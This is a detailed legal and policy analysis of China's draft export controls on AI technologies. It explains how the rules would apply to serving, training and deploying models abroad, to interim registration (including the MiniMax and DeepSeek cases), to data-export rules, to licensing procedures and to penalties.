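- Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing would rather have companies do their research and hold their intellectual property at home, and earn money from access and operations in other countries. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports the remark. Holding intellectual property at home suggests the second reading, but operations in other countries could include foreign servers.

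Liu Hongmei, one of the two Dacheng lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies could apply for licenses to export restricted technologies and that the rules would not disrupt their existing plans abroad. Her comments give applicants some reason to expect approval, but they do not settle whether a firm that sells only API access has to apply.

A cautious firm would assume that using a data center abroad counts as an export. It could also avoid the question by splitting the service. A foreign data center can check customers' passwords, handle billing and forward requests without holding any restricted weights, while chips in China run the model.

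When Chinese firms serve foreign users from data centers in China, every request has to travel to China and back, and foreign demand uses up advanced chips that the firms struggle to buy at home. Some customers and regulators also object to sending data to China. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, which the company stored in China. Serving users from abroad helps with all three problems, so the uncertainty over APIs affects something firms have good reasons to do.

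### Serving a model in six different ways

The table shows how the ministry's test applies once the revised catalogue takes effect. All rows except the last two assume a closed model that meets one of the draft's limits for restricted models. In the last two, the model is either a small version or one whose weights the developer publishes.

| Arrangement | Is it an export? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
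| API served from computers in China | Out of scope | Ministry's statement |
| Weights in a company-owned overseas facility | In scope, with a simplified license available | Ministry's statement; unclear whether selling only API access changes the result |
| Weights on leased compute or a foreign company's cloud | Probably in scope | Analysis of the ministry's general rule; the ministry has not addressed leases |
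| Weights on a foreign customer's own servers | In scope | Ministry's statement on local deployment |
| Small model on a phone | Out of scope | Ministry's statement; "lightweight" has no published limit |
| New open-weight release | In scope, with an automatic license available | Ministry's statement |

Leasing servers abroad is the most important uncertain case because so many Chinese firms do it. According to EconoTimes, a person briefed on the matter told Reuters that researchers at major Chinese AI labs were seeking guidance on whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad. Under the ministry's test, server ownership should not matter, because the weights leave China whether a firm uses its own data center or leases space in someone else's. The labs may be asking a narrower question, such as which license they would need or whether API service is exempt.

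Encryption complicates the leased case a little. A firm can encrypt the weights before sending them, and some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in protected memory that the owner of the data center cannot normally read. Since 2016, American export rules have not counted sending or storing certain technology abroad as an export if it stays encrypted from end to end and meets some other conditions. The Chinese ministries have announced nothing similar. Encrypted weights on a machine in Johor have still left China, so encryption would more plausibly help a firm show that the risk is under control than that there was no export.

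Installing a Chinese model on a foreign bank's own servers is much easier to classify as an export, because the bank holds the weights and could copy them, and the supplier would find it hard to take them back. Such sales are the clearest example of local deployment abroad, and they are common because banks, hospitals and government offices often refuse to send their data to an outside supplier.

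Most models covered by the exemption for phones and other devices would be below the draft's limits anyway. At 4 bits per weight, a 2-trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, far more than a phone can hold. Developers instead put a much smaller model on the phone, which they may have trained to imitate the large one. A 3-billion-parameter model would take up about 1.5 gigabytes at the same precision. The exemption is still useful because it makes clear to firms that a small model does not become restricted merely because it came from a restricted one.

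It is unclear how large a "lightweight" deployment can be. Chinese suppliers sell servers with a model installed that customers can run in an office without an internet connection. A supplier might argue that such a server is outside the controls because it is a device, or because it is a product made with listed technology, which the ministry says the controls don't cover. Both arguments seem weak for a restricted model, because the weights are themselves listed technology and installing them on a server does not stop the buyer from copying them.

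Coding agents raise a related problem because many consist of a program on the customer's laptop that calls a large model over the network. The model can stay in China, but the laptop program may contain planning or tool-selection software that meets the draft's limits for agents. The ministry exempted on-device deployment for large-model technology but did not say whether the exemption also applies to agents. If the developer had already published the program as open source, the public-domain exclusion would exempt it from the controls.

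An open-weight release counts as an export even if the developer has no particular foreign recipient in mind. By the ministry's logic, making the files available worldwide is enough. The ministry made no exception for a developer that uploads the weights only to a Chinese website, where they remain in China until somebody abroad downloads them.

### Training abroad, step by step

The test is harder to apply to training because the restricted weights do not exist when training begins. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou plans a closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters and rents a cluster in Johor to train it. The planned size is above the draft's limit, so the model's source code is restricted technology from the start. The ministry has not published how the test applies to training, so what follows is mostly analysis.

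**Sending the code.** The developer first copies its training program to Johor. This is an export under the ministry's test because restricted source code that was in China is now also in Malaysia. The ministry's list of cases for automatic licenses supports this conclusion. It refers to technology exports by Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centers abroad, so the ministry must think that setting up and using such a center can involve exports. The draft excludes public tools that the developer downloads for the job.

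The most valuable file may be the training program's configuration, though it may be only a few kilobytes. It sets, among other things, how quickly the weights change, how many examples the cluster processes at once, and the proportions of code, web pages and mathematics in the training data. Developers learn good settings from many expensive experiments, so the file can contain much of the training know-how that the draft restricts.

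To continue training an existing model abroad, the developer also has to send a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights. If the model is closed and was made in China, the developer would be exporting a restricted model before training on the foreign cluster starts.

**Running the job.** Engineers in Hangzhou start the program and monitor its progress. The chips in Johor change the weights millions of times, all within Malaysia. Nothing restricted moves from China to Malaysia unless the engineers send new code or settings. They probably will, because things go wrong during long runs and the engineers have to fix the program. Each substantial revision could be another export, so a license that covered only the original files would be of little use.

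**Saving checkpoints.** The program regularly saves the model's state, called a checkpoint, to disks in Johor. Checkpoints can be restricted technology, but these were made abroad and have never been in China, so saving them is not a transfer from inside China to outside. If the developer moves them from Johor to Indonesia, that is not such a transfer either, at least on a literal reading of the test.

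Checkpoints are also large enough to influence where developers keep them. At 2 bytes per weight, the weights of a 2.5-trillion-parameter model take up 5 terabytes. A common training method stores about 12 more bytes per weight so that training can resume exactly where it stopped, for a total checkpoint of about 35 terabytes. Over a steady 10-gigabit-per-second connection, sending the weights takes a little over an hour, and sending the full checkpoint takes nearly eight. A developer might therefore copy the weights back to China and leave most full checkpoints on disks abroad.

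**Bringing the weights back to China.** Moving the finished weights from Malaysia to China is an import, so China's export controls do not apply to this step, though China also regulates technology imports. The engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives in March 2025 also brought their model back to China.

**Keeping a copy abroad.** The developer might also leave the finished weights in Johor to serve foreign customers. Whether this counts as an export is perhaps the most consequential open question about training. The ministry says that local deployment abroad of a restricted technology is in scope. Read alone, that sentence covers any restricted model on a foreign server, but read with the test before it, it covers only models that moved from China, which would exclude these weights.

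The second interpretation is stronger, because the ministry called movement out of China the core of the matter and the regulations also define exports by such movement. But officials could reasonably argue that the architecture, code and know-how came from China, and that the developer used them to make the finished model. If leaving a copy abroad needed no approval, firms could avoid licenses for their best models by training them in Malaysia.

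The United States has long applied export rules to certain foreign products made with American technology. China announced a similar rule for rare earths in October 2025, covering some foreign-made goods that contained Chinese materials or whose makers used Chinese technology, but suspended it a month later. The ministry's explanation of the AI draft contains no comparable rule. Because the ministry has written such a rule before, its absence here is a reason not to assume that every product made abroad with Chinese code counts as a Chinese export.

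The developer can easily lose this advantage. Firms often do the heaviest training abroad, then teach the model at home to follow instructions or to avoid answers that Chinese regulators would object to. If the Hangzhou developer improves the weights in China and sends the new version back to Johor, it exports a restricted model, because the new version was made in China. Even sending back an unchanged copy would move the weights out of China, although stopping it would achieve little if the same files were still in Johor.

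A firm that wants to rely on the foreign origin of its weights would need records showing which cluster produced each version, what the firm sent from China and when, and whether any later version passed through China. Without these records, an official comparing identical files in Hangzhou and Johor could not tell which was the copy.

### Foreign subsidiaries and engineers in China

Many Chinese firms rent foreign chips through a subsidiary. If the subsidiary hires its own researchers, writes its own program and trains a model in Malaysia, no restricted technology has left China and the model was not exported from China. Having Chinese shareholders does not affect the transfer test.

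Few subsidiaries are likely to be that independent. More often, the parent supplies the code and its engineers run the job. In that case, the parent exports the code to its subsidiary, even though both belong to the same group. The subsidiary could still say that the finished weights originated abroad, but not that the project involved no export.

It is also unclear what makes a technology Chinese. Announcement No. 48 lists transfers of "domestic technology" that firms must register, but it doesn't define the term, which could mean technology located in China or technology owned by a Chinese company. The ministry's transfer test supports the first reading. Under the second, a model that a subsidiary trained in Malaysia for its Chinese parent could be domestic technology from the day it was finished.

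Relying on a subsidiary alone is also risky because of a separate set of rules, the government's June regulations on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026. They link the review of overseas investments and company structures to technology export licensing and the rules on cross-border data, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* (ODI stands for outbound direct investment). Technology therefore remains subject to the licensing rules even if a firm creates a foreign company, and the government may review the investment itself.

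The Manus case shows why the government wanted these rules. Manus moved employees and operations from China to Singapore before Meta bought it. Free Malaysia Today's *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports that the rules ban unapproved cross-border transfers of talent in sensitive sectors, which targets moves like Manus's. The Chinese authorities ordered Meta to unwind the purchase even though Manus had by then become a Singapore company, so they evidently did not think that relocating exempted it from Chinese control.

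The regulations also cover know-how that people carry abroad. Free Malaysia Today quotes a ban on transferring export-prohibited technology "by means of sending technical personnel across borders" or by organizing people to work in other countries. GMT8 Press' *China’s New Outbound Investment Rules Signal a Harder Line on AI* reports that the ban extends to technical guidance, training programs and similar arrangements, and that exports of restricted technology need authorization. A firm that posts its best model-training engineers to Johor could therefore breach the regulations even if they take no files with them.

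It is less clear whether engineers transfer know-how when they stay in Hangzhou and operate the Johor cluster remotely. That should depend on whether anybody abroad receives it. An engineer who starts a job, reads an error message and restarts the job from a checkpoint teaches the Malaysian landlord almost nothing. The program and its settings may be exports, but operating the machines transfers little beyond them.

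The same engineer might spend an hour on a video call explaining to the subsidiary's staff how to keep a large training run stable. This transfers know-how from China to Malaysia even though no file is sent. It is technical guidance, and the regulations on technology exports have always covered technical services. Joint research is a less clear case, but the ministry lists joint research with foreign resources among the technology exports that could receive an automatic license, so it clearly thinks that collaboration can transfer restricted technology.

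None of this is an official ruling on remote work. The outbound investment rules bind investors, so they might not cover a company in China that directly rents chips abroad without a subsidiary or any other investment there, though it would still have to follow the catalogue. Firms have an interest in getting these questions answered, because otherwise they might keep all contact with foreign staff to a minimum when a simple rule about training sessions would have been enough.

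### Moving training data out of China

The catalogue controls technology, while the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces separate rules on sending data abroad. A license from the Ministry of Commerce does not replace the Cyberspace Administration's approval. The Hangzhou developer may therefore need the ministry's permission to send its training program abroad and the Cyberspace Administration's permission to send the text and images that the program will process.

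Any amount of important data requires the government's security assessment. For personal information, the requirements depend on how many people the data describes. Under the rules of March 2024, a company that does not operate critical infrastructure faces these thresholds, counted from 1 January of each year:

| Personal information sent abroad | Usual requirement |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 people, nothing sensitive | None of the three procedures below |
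| 100,000 to 1 million people, nothing sensitive | A standard contract with the recipient, or certification |
| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | A standard contract with the recipient, or certification |
| More than 1 million people, or sensitive information on more than 10,000 | A security assessment |

Sensitive information includes health records, financial accounts and precise location histories. The developer of a chatbot with tens of millions of Chinese users could easily pass the highest threshold by sending a year's conversations to Johor for training. Removing names would not necessarily help, since people reveal a lot about themselves in conversations. Chinese law does not treat anonymized data as personal information, but the developer would have to make sure that nobody could re-identify the users.

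Public web pages are harder to assess. A large collection of them names far more than a million people, mostly in news stories, forum posts and company websites. Chinese law lets companies process, within reasonable limits, personal information that is already public, but this does not clearly settle how to count the people in a training set of trillions of words. If every person named counted, nearly every developer of a general Chinese-language model would have to go to the regulator.

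The security assessment is also slow. The company must first do its own risk assessment and then apply through its provincial regulator. The national regulator has 45 working days (about nine weeks) from accepting the application, and can take longer in complicated cases. An approval normally lasts three years. By contrast, the Ministry of Commerce says that companies would get automatic licenses for technology almost as soon as they file. For a firm with important data, the security assessment could easily delay training more than licensing the program would.

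If a developer keeps its full data collection in China and streams small portions to foreign chips during training, the regulator still counts that as an export of data. It even counts data that stays on a server in China if people or organizations abroad can look it up or download it. The ministry is less strict about models and lets foreign customers use a restricted model in China as much as they like.

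Carrying data abroad on hard drives does not avoid these rules either. The engineers who carried drives to Malaysia in 2025 took data out of China, just as they would have by sending it over a network. Whether their company needed an assessment depends on what the files contained, which is not public.

A developer can reduce the amount of data it exports from China by collecting data abroad. If its subsidiary downloads foreign web pages straight to servers in Malaysia, that data never passes through China. The 2024 rules also exempt foreign personal information that a company brings to China for processing and then sends out again, provided it adds no Chinese personal information or important data. For example, a firm could clean foreign customer records in Hangzhou and return them to Johor, but it would lose the exemption if it added its Chinese users' conversations.

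It is unclear how the data rules apply to finished models. A model can memorize and later reproduce parts of its training data, especially passages that appeared many times. If a firm trains a model in China on important data and sends the weights abroad, some of that data may go with them. The draft addresses part of this risk by restricting such models directly. The two authorities have not said whether the firm would need a security assessment for the weights as well as an export license.

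## What firms must register already

Since 16 October 2026, a company that wants to export any of the 40 technologies listed in the October draft must first register the export on the Ministry of Commerce's online platform for technology trade. The ministry gave no grace period, and the duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies do not yet need a license for the listed technologies, unless the existing catalogue already restricts them.

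The ministry said in answers published by Xinhua that the aim is to find out how much demand there is to export these technologies, manage them better and guard against risks. Officials thus learn who is sending what to whom while they are still working on the final rules. Token Runner rightly says that registration is not a license. Announcement No. 48 contains no criteria for approving an entry, no deadline for a reply and no power to refuse.

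China already had a registration system for technology exports that need no license. Under the older rules, a company normally registers the contract within 60 days after it takes effect, and the contract is valid even without registration. Interim registration, by contrast, must come before the export.

The duty to register applies to all 40 technologies, including the 14 that the draft would prohibit. Read literally, this means a firm could still export a model trained on core data if it registered first. That would be unwise, because registering would alert the ministry to an export it intends to ban, and China's data laws would still apply.

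### The form and who fills it in

The exporter enters basic information about itself and the recipient, the destination country or region, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the export. It may combine several technologies in one entry if it sends them to the same recipient at the same time. Otherwise it should in principle make separate entries. A developer that sends a new version of a listed model every month to subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia would have to make 36 entries a year.

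Exporters must judge for themselves whether the draft lists their technology, though the ministry invites them to contact it if they have trouble. That judgment is easy for a closed model with 3 trillion parameters but harder for a smaller model that may be in the global top 10.

A firm in doubt will probably register, because doing so takes little more than paperwork. But the government then learns about the firm's plans abroad. The entry might also count against the firm if the firm later argued that the same model was below the limits and needed no license.

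### The four triggers

商务部、科技部, the two ministries behind the notice, require registration in four cases:

1. The exporter transfers ownership of a technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property.
2. The owner licenses domestic technology for use abroad.
3. A foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of domestic technology.
4. The ministry explicitly requires registration in some other case, by notice or similar means.

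The three specific triggers concern legal rights, but the ministry's test for future licenses concerns the movement of technology out of China. If an American company bought a developer in Hangzhou and left all its servers in place, the change of control would require registration even though no files had left China. If the developer instead copied its weights to its own machines in Johor, technology would have left China, but it is hard to say which trigger would apply.

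The change-of-control trigger could affect many start-ups, because Chinese technology companies often put a holding company in the Cayman Islands or Singapore above the business in China. A Beijing start-up that did this now would have a foreign parent, though its Chinese founders might still control the whole group. The notice doesn't explain whether "actual controller" means the holding company or the founders.

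Ting Peng, a trade compliance partner at BZW Law Firm, thinks the duty goes beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect cross-border investments, intellectual property deals and corporate transactions, particularly in biopharmaceuticals (China Money Network, 2026). The wording on control supports Peng's reading.

### Weights on the firm's own servers abroad

If the Hangzhou developer copies a restricted model to a data center in Malaysia that it owns directly rather than through a subsidiary, it keeps ownership of the weights, and no foreign party gains control of them. The only remaining grounds for registration are the licensing trigger and whatever the ministry may require by notice.

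The Chinese wording of the licensing trigger leaves some doubt because it refers to authorizing domestic technology for use abroad without specifying a recipient. An official could argue that a company authorizes such use when its management approves the copy. The copy would also be an export under the future catalogue, and it would be odd to collect information about exports but leave out such a common kind.

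The narrower reading is still better. The notice gives the licensing of intellectual property as its example, and a company can't license something to itself. The form also requires details of a recipient, which suggests that the ministries had two parties in mind. If every movement of files abroad already required registration, the ministry would hardly need the power to add further cases.

The ministry could use that power to close the gap at any time, and could do so without telling the public, since a "notice" might be a letter to a single company. A developer that has received no such letter can fairly argue that it need not register a copy on its own servers, but it may prefer to register anyway because an entry takes little effort.

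The result is much the same when the Chinese company rents the chips directly. The provider supplies machines and electricity and gets no right to use the model. Some hosting contracts do give the provider a limited license to store and copy the customer's files for backups and for moving data between machines. On a very literal reading, the customer has then licensed its weights for use abroad. The ministries probably did not intend this, but a lawyer would want to check the clause.

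### Subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia

Few firms will own or rent machines abroad without a subsidiary. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, so its parent can license technology to it.

A parent company in China that licenses a listed model to its Singapore subsidiary should register. The notice makes no exception for transfers within a group, and the parent can name the subsidiary as the recipient. The parent should register even if it charges no royalty, although it would then have to decide what value to enter. The same probably applies to a subsidiary in Hong Kong, because Chinese trade rules generally treat Hong Kong as outside the border.

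In some corporate groups, it is less clear that the parent has licensed anything to its subsidiary. A Singapore subsidiary might only sign the lease and pay the bills, while engineers in Hangzhou load the model, hold the passwords and run the service. The subsidiary then does not need the weights and may have no right to them. But if it sells access to the model under its own name, it needs the parent's permission to use the model, whether or not that permission is in writing.

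The same applies to training programs. A parent that lets its Malaysian subsidiary use the source code for a planned model of 2.5 trillion parameters is licensing listed technology, even before the weights exist. If the group's contracts later give the subsidiary ownership of the finished model, the parent may also have transferred ownership of Chinese technology, depending on whether the undefined term "domestic technology" includes a model trained abroad.

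In April 2026, before the draft came out, Liu Xiayi and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun reported in *AI 企业出海（三）* that regulators were reviewing core AI technology increasingly closely and looking beyond changes in formal ownership. Their observation concerns the earlier rules, so it doesn't help interpret the exact wording of the four triggers. But it suggests that officials would be less likely to accept an unwritten arrangement within a group as a reason not to register.

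### Contracts already running on 16 October

The registration requirement covers exports that a company had started but not finished by 16 October. Leonhard Xu, a senior consultant at the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics, also emphasized that the requirement applied immediately, even to ongoing exports, China Money Network reports. The notice doesn't define when an export is finished. The answers in the table are interpretations of how the wording applies to a closed model that meets one of the draft's limits.

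| Position on 16 October | Register? |
|---|---|
| The developer sold the weights outright, delivered them in September and owes nothing more | Probably not |
| The developer has signed a license but not yet sent the weights | Yes, before sending them |
| The developer has delivered one version and owes the customer updates | Yes, at least for updates that also meet a limit |
| A foreign subsidiary is halfway through a training run and still receives revised code from its parent | Probably |
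| The developer has delivered everything, but the customer's license runs until 2028 | Unclear |

The last case depends on whether licensing a technology is a single act or continues as long as the customer may use it. If it continues, firms would have to review all their foreign licenses, including some that are years old, and register every one that covers a listed technology. The ministry wants to learn about demand for exports, which fits new transfers better than old ones, but "not yet finished" could easily describe a license with two years left.

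A company can't register in advance for an export it began in August. The notice sets no deadline for registering late, and it doesn't order firms to stop deliveries until they register. The obvious precaution is to register before sending the next file.

### MiniMax and DeepSeek

Yuyuan Tantian announced in a post late on Thursday, 22 October, that DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). If the post is right, registration took them at most six days, including a weekend.

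MiniMax confirmed in a Hong Kong stock exchange filing the next evening that it had completed the technology export registration required for the open-source release and overseas licensing of certain models, some recently released and others expected soon, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The company's shares had closed more than 16% higher that day, 东方财富网's *MiniMax：完成若干模型的开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reports. The filing came after the market closed, so it can't have caused the rise, but the previous night's post may have.

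MiniMax didn't name any models or give their sizes. Its main open models of 2025, M1 and M2, had 456 billion and 230 billion parameters, far below the draft's limit of 2 trillion. Its newer models may be much larger, or MiniMax may expect them to reach the global top 10. It may also have registered models that the draft doesn't list, as a precaution.

MiniMax registered models it had already released, which is odd because the public-domain exclusion should have covered them if their weights were public. MiniMax may have offered them only as a service until then, or it may have wanted to license something unpublished, such as training code or a version adapted for a customer.

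MiniMax's registration suggests that officials are flexible about the form. The company registered open-source releases, even though a model that anyone can download has no particular recipient or destination. It also registered models before their launch, apparently without waiting for each export. Its entries for recipient and country are not public.

None of this shows how the ministry treats overseas data centers. MiniMax's statement concerns open-source release and licensing, and does not mention weights on the company's own foreign servers, leased chips or training abroad. An overseas license could go to a foreign subsidiary that runs such servers, but it could just as well go to an unrelated customer.

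The notice provides only for registration, but news reports made the registrations sound more significant. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), for example, called them state approval. The registrations also did not open foreign markets to DeepSeek, because people abroad were already using its models, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* points out.

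DeepSeek's and MiniMax's registrations may still help with sales. A brokerage analyst quoted in 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) thought that many foreign customers had held back because of compliance risks and would now trust Chinese models more. In the same report, the founder of an AI start-up that sells to businesses abroad called the two cases an example for the whole industry. Other firms will find them hard to copy, since neither company has published its entries.

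Yuyuan Tantian is the only source for DeepSeek's registration. DeepSeek was not listed, so it did not have to disclose anything to an exchange. Zhipu, another large-model developer listed in Hong Kong, is not known to have made a filing like MiniMax's. This is weak evidence about whether Zhipu has registered, because MiniMax's announcement was voluntary, according to 东方财富网's *MINIMAX-W：完成若干模型开源及海外授权使用所需的技术出口登记手续* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent would have even less reason to tell investors about registering.

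### Penalties

Announcement No. 48 sets no penalty for failing to register. The Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export allow fines of one to five times the illegal income for exporting a restricted technology without a license, but a technology that appears only in the draft is not yet restricted. The ministry has not said whether any of the penalties in the Foreign Trade Law apply to a missed registration.

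A firm that ignores the duty would still be taking a risk, because the same ministry will decide on its license applications once the revised catalogue takes effect. The ministry could ask why an earlier version of the model was already running in Johor without being registered on the platform. Foreign customers and investors may also start to ask for proof of registration before they sign.

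## How licensing would work and why ownership of the data center matters

When the revised catalogue takes effect, licensing will replace interim registration, and a company will need a license before it exports a restricted technology. The ordinary license takes up to nine weeks of official review, plus the time the exporter needs to agree on a contract. The Ministry of Commerce also promises an automatic license, which it would issue almost as soon as the exporter files. A company could use the automatic license if it puts a closed model in its own data center abroad, but may have to apply for the ordinary one if it rents chips in somebody else's.

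### The ordinary license, step by step

Exporters of technologies in the current catalogue already need the ordinary license. Its rules come from the Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export and from measures that the two ministries issued in 2009. The Japanese trade promotion agency JETRO describes the procedure in *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide by the law firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu:

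1. The exporter applies to the commerce department of its province for a letter of intent.
2. Commerce and science officials review the application within 30 working days of receiving the documents, or about six weeks.
3. If they approve, the exporter receives the letter of intent. Under the 2009 measures, it may not hold substantive negotiations with the foreign party or make binding promises before then.
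4. The exporter negotiates and signs the contract. The letter of intent is valid for three years.
5. The exporter applies for the license itself. It submits the contract with a Chinese translation, a list of the technical materials it will send, and proof of both parties' legal status. If the technology is a state secret, it also needs a separate secrecy approval.
6. Officials decide within another 15 working days, or about three weeks.

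Provincial authorities handle these applications, while the central ministries write the catalogue and the rules. When ByteDance sought permission to export TikTok's technology in September 2020, it applied to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau, which has the powers of a provincial one. No decision had become public by the time the sale fell through. For dual-use licenses, however, the province passes the application to the Ministry of Commerce for review. JETRO concludes that exporting a technology that is both in the catalogue and on the dual-use lists requires only the dual-use license.

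DeepSeek would therefore apply in Zhejiang and MiniMax in Shanghai, unless the ministries decide to handle large models themselves. They have reason to consider this because a provincial office, though it knows its local companies well, may have little experience judging how a model's weights could be misused.

The review has a trade part and a technical part. In the trade part, officials check that the export fits China's trade and industrial policies, helps the economy and respects China's international commitments. In the technical part, they check whether the export threatens national security, fits science and technology policy, and helps China sell large plants and high-tech products.

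These criteria suit the export of a steelworks better than the export of an AI model. None of them mentions who will use the technology or who owns the data center where it will be kept. For dual-use exports, by contrast, officials must consider the destination, the end user and the exporter's record. Officials applying these criteria could consider a data center's foreign ownership under the national security criterion, but applicants can't tell from the criteria how much it would count against them.

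The procedure is also written for exporters that have a foreign customer for their technology. A firm that rents chips in Malaysia has no such customer. Its chip provider acquires no technology, so the rental agreement is not a technology export contract. The firm could license the model to its own foreign subsidiary and submit that contract instead. It is unclear what a firm without a foreign subsidiary would submit.

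Past practice gives little indication of how licensing would work, because the authorities do not publish the number of applications or the penalties they have imposed. JETRO calls the system's operation opaque. Nobody outside the government knows how often officials meet the legal limits of 30 and 15 working days.

### Penalties for exporting without a license

Exporting a restricted technology without a license can be a crime. In less serious cases, the authorities can punish the exporter under customs law, or the Ministry of Commerce can issue a warning, confiscate the illegal income and impose a fine of one to five times that income. If an exporter has a license but goes beyond its terms, the fine is one to three times the illegal income.

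Dual-use fines are higher. According to JETRO, they are five to ten times the illegal income if that income is at least 500,000 yuan, and between 500,000 and 3 million yuan if it is less.

If a firm ran a restricted model in Johor without a license and earned 20 million yuan from it, officials might treat all of that as illegal income. The firm would then lose the 20 million and also pay a fine of 20 to 100 million yuan. But a firm that copied the model to its own machines for research might have no income from the export, and because the fine is a multiple of that income, it would be zero. The serious risks for such a firm are criminal charges and trouble with its next license application.

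Customs officers can't inspect weights that a company sends over a network, so a bank is more likely to discover that a license is missing. In its answers on solar technology, published by Xinhua, the ministry says exporters need their license for foreign exchange, banking, tax and customs formalities. A developer whose Malaysian subsidiary pays it for using a model might therefore have to show the license when the money arrives in China. If the subsidiary pays nothing, there may be no such check.

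### What qualifies for an automatic license

The ministry named four cases that bear on computing abroad:

- Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centers abroad
- deployment on a company's own cloud abroad
- joint research that uses foreign resources
- open-source release of AI technology

Trial production of chips at foreign factories and work on international standards also qualify. The ministry promises further help for some exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, but only for cooperation such as capacity building and technology sharing.

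The joint research case could help some firms that rent chips. If a Chinese developer and a Malaysian university train a model together on leased compute, the developer could argue that the chips are foreign resources and that its source code qualifies. But a data center owner that only provides the machines is not a research partner, and selling access to the finished model would be hard to call research.

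Ownership matters mainly for closed models and for unpublished training code, since a developer can run a published model on anyone's machines.

The ministry has not described the procedure for an automatic license, and the current Regulations contain no such procedure for restricted technology. Chinese law has long used automatic licenses for some goods that companies may trade freely but that the government wants to monitor. For those goods, officials must grant the license if the trader applies before customs clearance. The ministries could adopt the same rule for AI, or they could keep the right to refuse, since restricted technology is by definition not free to export.

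Licensing could also follow the dual-use system, where exporters in some cases enter information online and receive an export certificate. According to JETRO, each certificate covers only one export. That would be quick for a single transfer but tedious for a company that sends new versions of its models every few weeks.

### Why the ministry trusts a company's own cloud

In the answers published by Xinhua, the ministry says a company's own cloud gets easier treatment because the risk there is "relatively controllable". It doesn't specify the risk, which is presumably that the technology spreads or escapes control.

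A company that owns its data center decides who may enter, who holds the administrator passwords and who replaces failed disks. If it leases the data center, the landlord's technicians usually handle some of this. If it rents virtual machines, the landlord's software runs underneath its own and can normally read the data it holds in memory, including the model weights, although some recent Nvidia chips have protected memory meant to prevent this. The Chinese authorities can order a Chinese company to delete a model from its own machines abroad, but they have no comparable power over a Malaysian landlord.

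Ownership protects much less against other dangers. Malaysian police can enter a Chinese-owned building with a court order, and hackers can attack it over the network. A start-up's first data center may well be easier to break into than one that Microsoft runs. The preference for company-owned facilities makes most sense if the ministry cares more about who can give orders at the site than about how secure it is.

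### Where ownership is unclear

The ministry has defined neither "self-built and self-operated" nor "own cloud". A strict reading of the first phrase would exclude a company that bought a finished data center. AsiaOne's report mentions only companies "operating their own computing centres overseas" and leaves out the condition that they built them. A company that hired a contractor to build its center should still qualify, because technology companies rarely do their own construction. A center owned by a local subsidiary should also qualify, since few overseas facilities would if the parent had to own them directly.

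The wording on clouds is looser than the wording on computing centers. In the Chinese text, the sentence on clouds gives a company's own cloud as an example of a place where the risk is relatively controllable, so other arrangements might also qualify. But it says automatic licensing *can* apply there, while the sentence on computing centers says it *applies*. Officials might therefore want more discretion over clouds.

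The draft is more precise about biomedicine than about AI. Announcement No. 48, from the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology, offers automatic licensing for outbound biomedical licensing deals that do not transfer ownership. A lawyer can check whether ownership transfers by reading the contract. The table shows how specific the ministry's wording on AI is.

| Where the closed model runs | Automatic license? | Reason |
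|---|---|---|
| The company's own servers in a center it built and runs | Yes | Both phrases fit |
| The company's own servers in a foreign-owned building | Unclear, but with a good case | It may be an "own cloud", but the company did not build the center |
| A joint venture with a local partner | Unclear | The ministry gives no minimum share and no test of control |
| Another Chinese company's cloud | Unclear | The cloud belongs to a Chinese company, but not to the exporter |
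| A foreign hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft) | Probably not | Neither phrase fits |

A developer that rents space for its own servers in a foreign-owned data center controls the machines, but not physical access to the building, the power or the cooling. It can lock its racks and encrypt its disks, and the landlord doesn't need to log in to the servers. Large cloud companies routinely run parts of their clouds in rented buildings, so an "own cloud" probably doesn't require owning the building. It is less clear whether this arrangement counts as a "self-built and self-operated computing center", because the developer built the cluster but not the data center that houses it.

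**Joint ventures.** Some companies need a local partner. Indonesia, Vietnam and Malaysia each have their own rules on data center licenses and foreign shareholdings, according to Liu Haiyan, a partner at the law firm Zhong Lun, in 第一财经's *AI与算力出海遭遇“隐性门槛”* (2026). Liu warns that companies setting up joint ventures often look only at the percentage of shares and neglect board seats, vetoes, access to data and control of operations. Regulators look at who actually has control and where technology, data and income go, Liu says. This advice is about foreign expansion in general, but it also fits the ministry's wording. If a Chinese company owns 70% of a center but its partner's engineers run the machines, the center is hardly "self-operated". If the company owns 49% and its own engineers run everything, it has a stronger case that the risk is low, but a weaker case that it owns the center.

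**Another Chinese company's cloud.** If Moonshot ran a closed model on Alibaba's cloud in Singapore, Moonshot would be the exporter. "Own" most naturally means the exporter's own, which would exclude Alibaba's cloud. The phrase about computing centers could include it, since it refers to centers that Chinese companies build and run without requiring the exporter to be the same company. The ministry's reasoning also supports including such clouds, because the authorities can give orders to both companies. Excluding them would hurt small developers most, as they can't afford to build data centers abroad.

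It is also unclear which data center operators count as Chinese. DayOne, for example, has Chinese roots but is headquartered in Singapore. The question matters most to ByteDance, the largest customer of such operators in Johor. ByteDance can argue that servers it owns in their buildings are its own cloud, but it has little basis for that argument if it leases the chips as well as the space.

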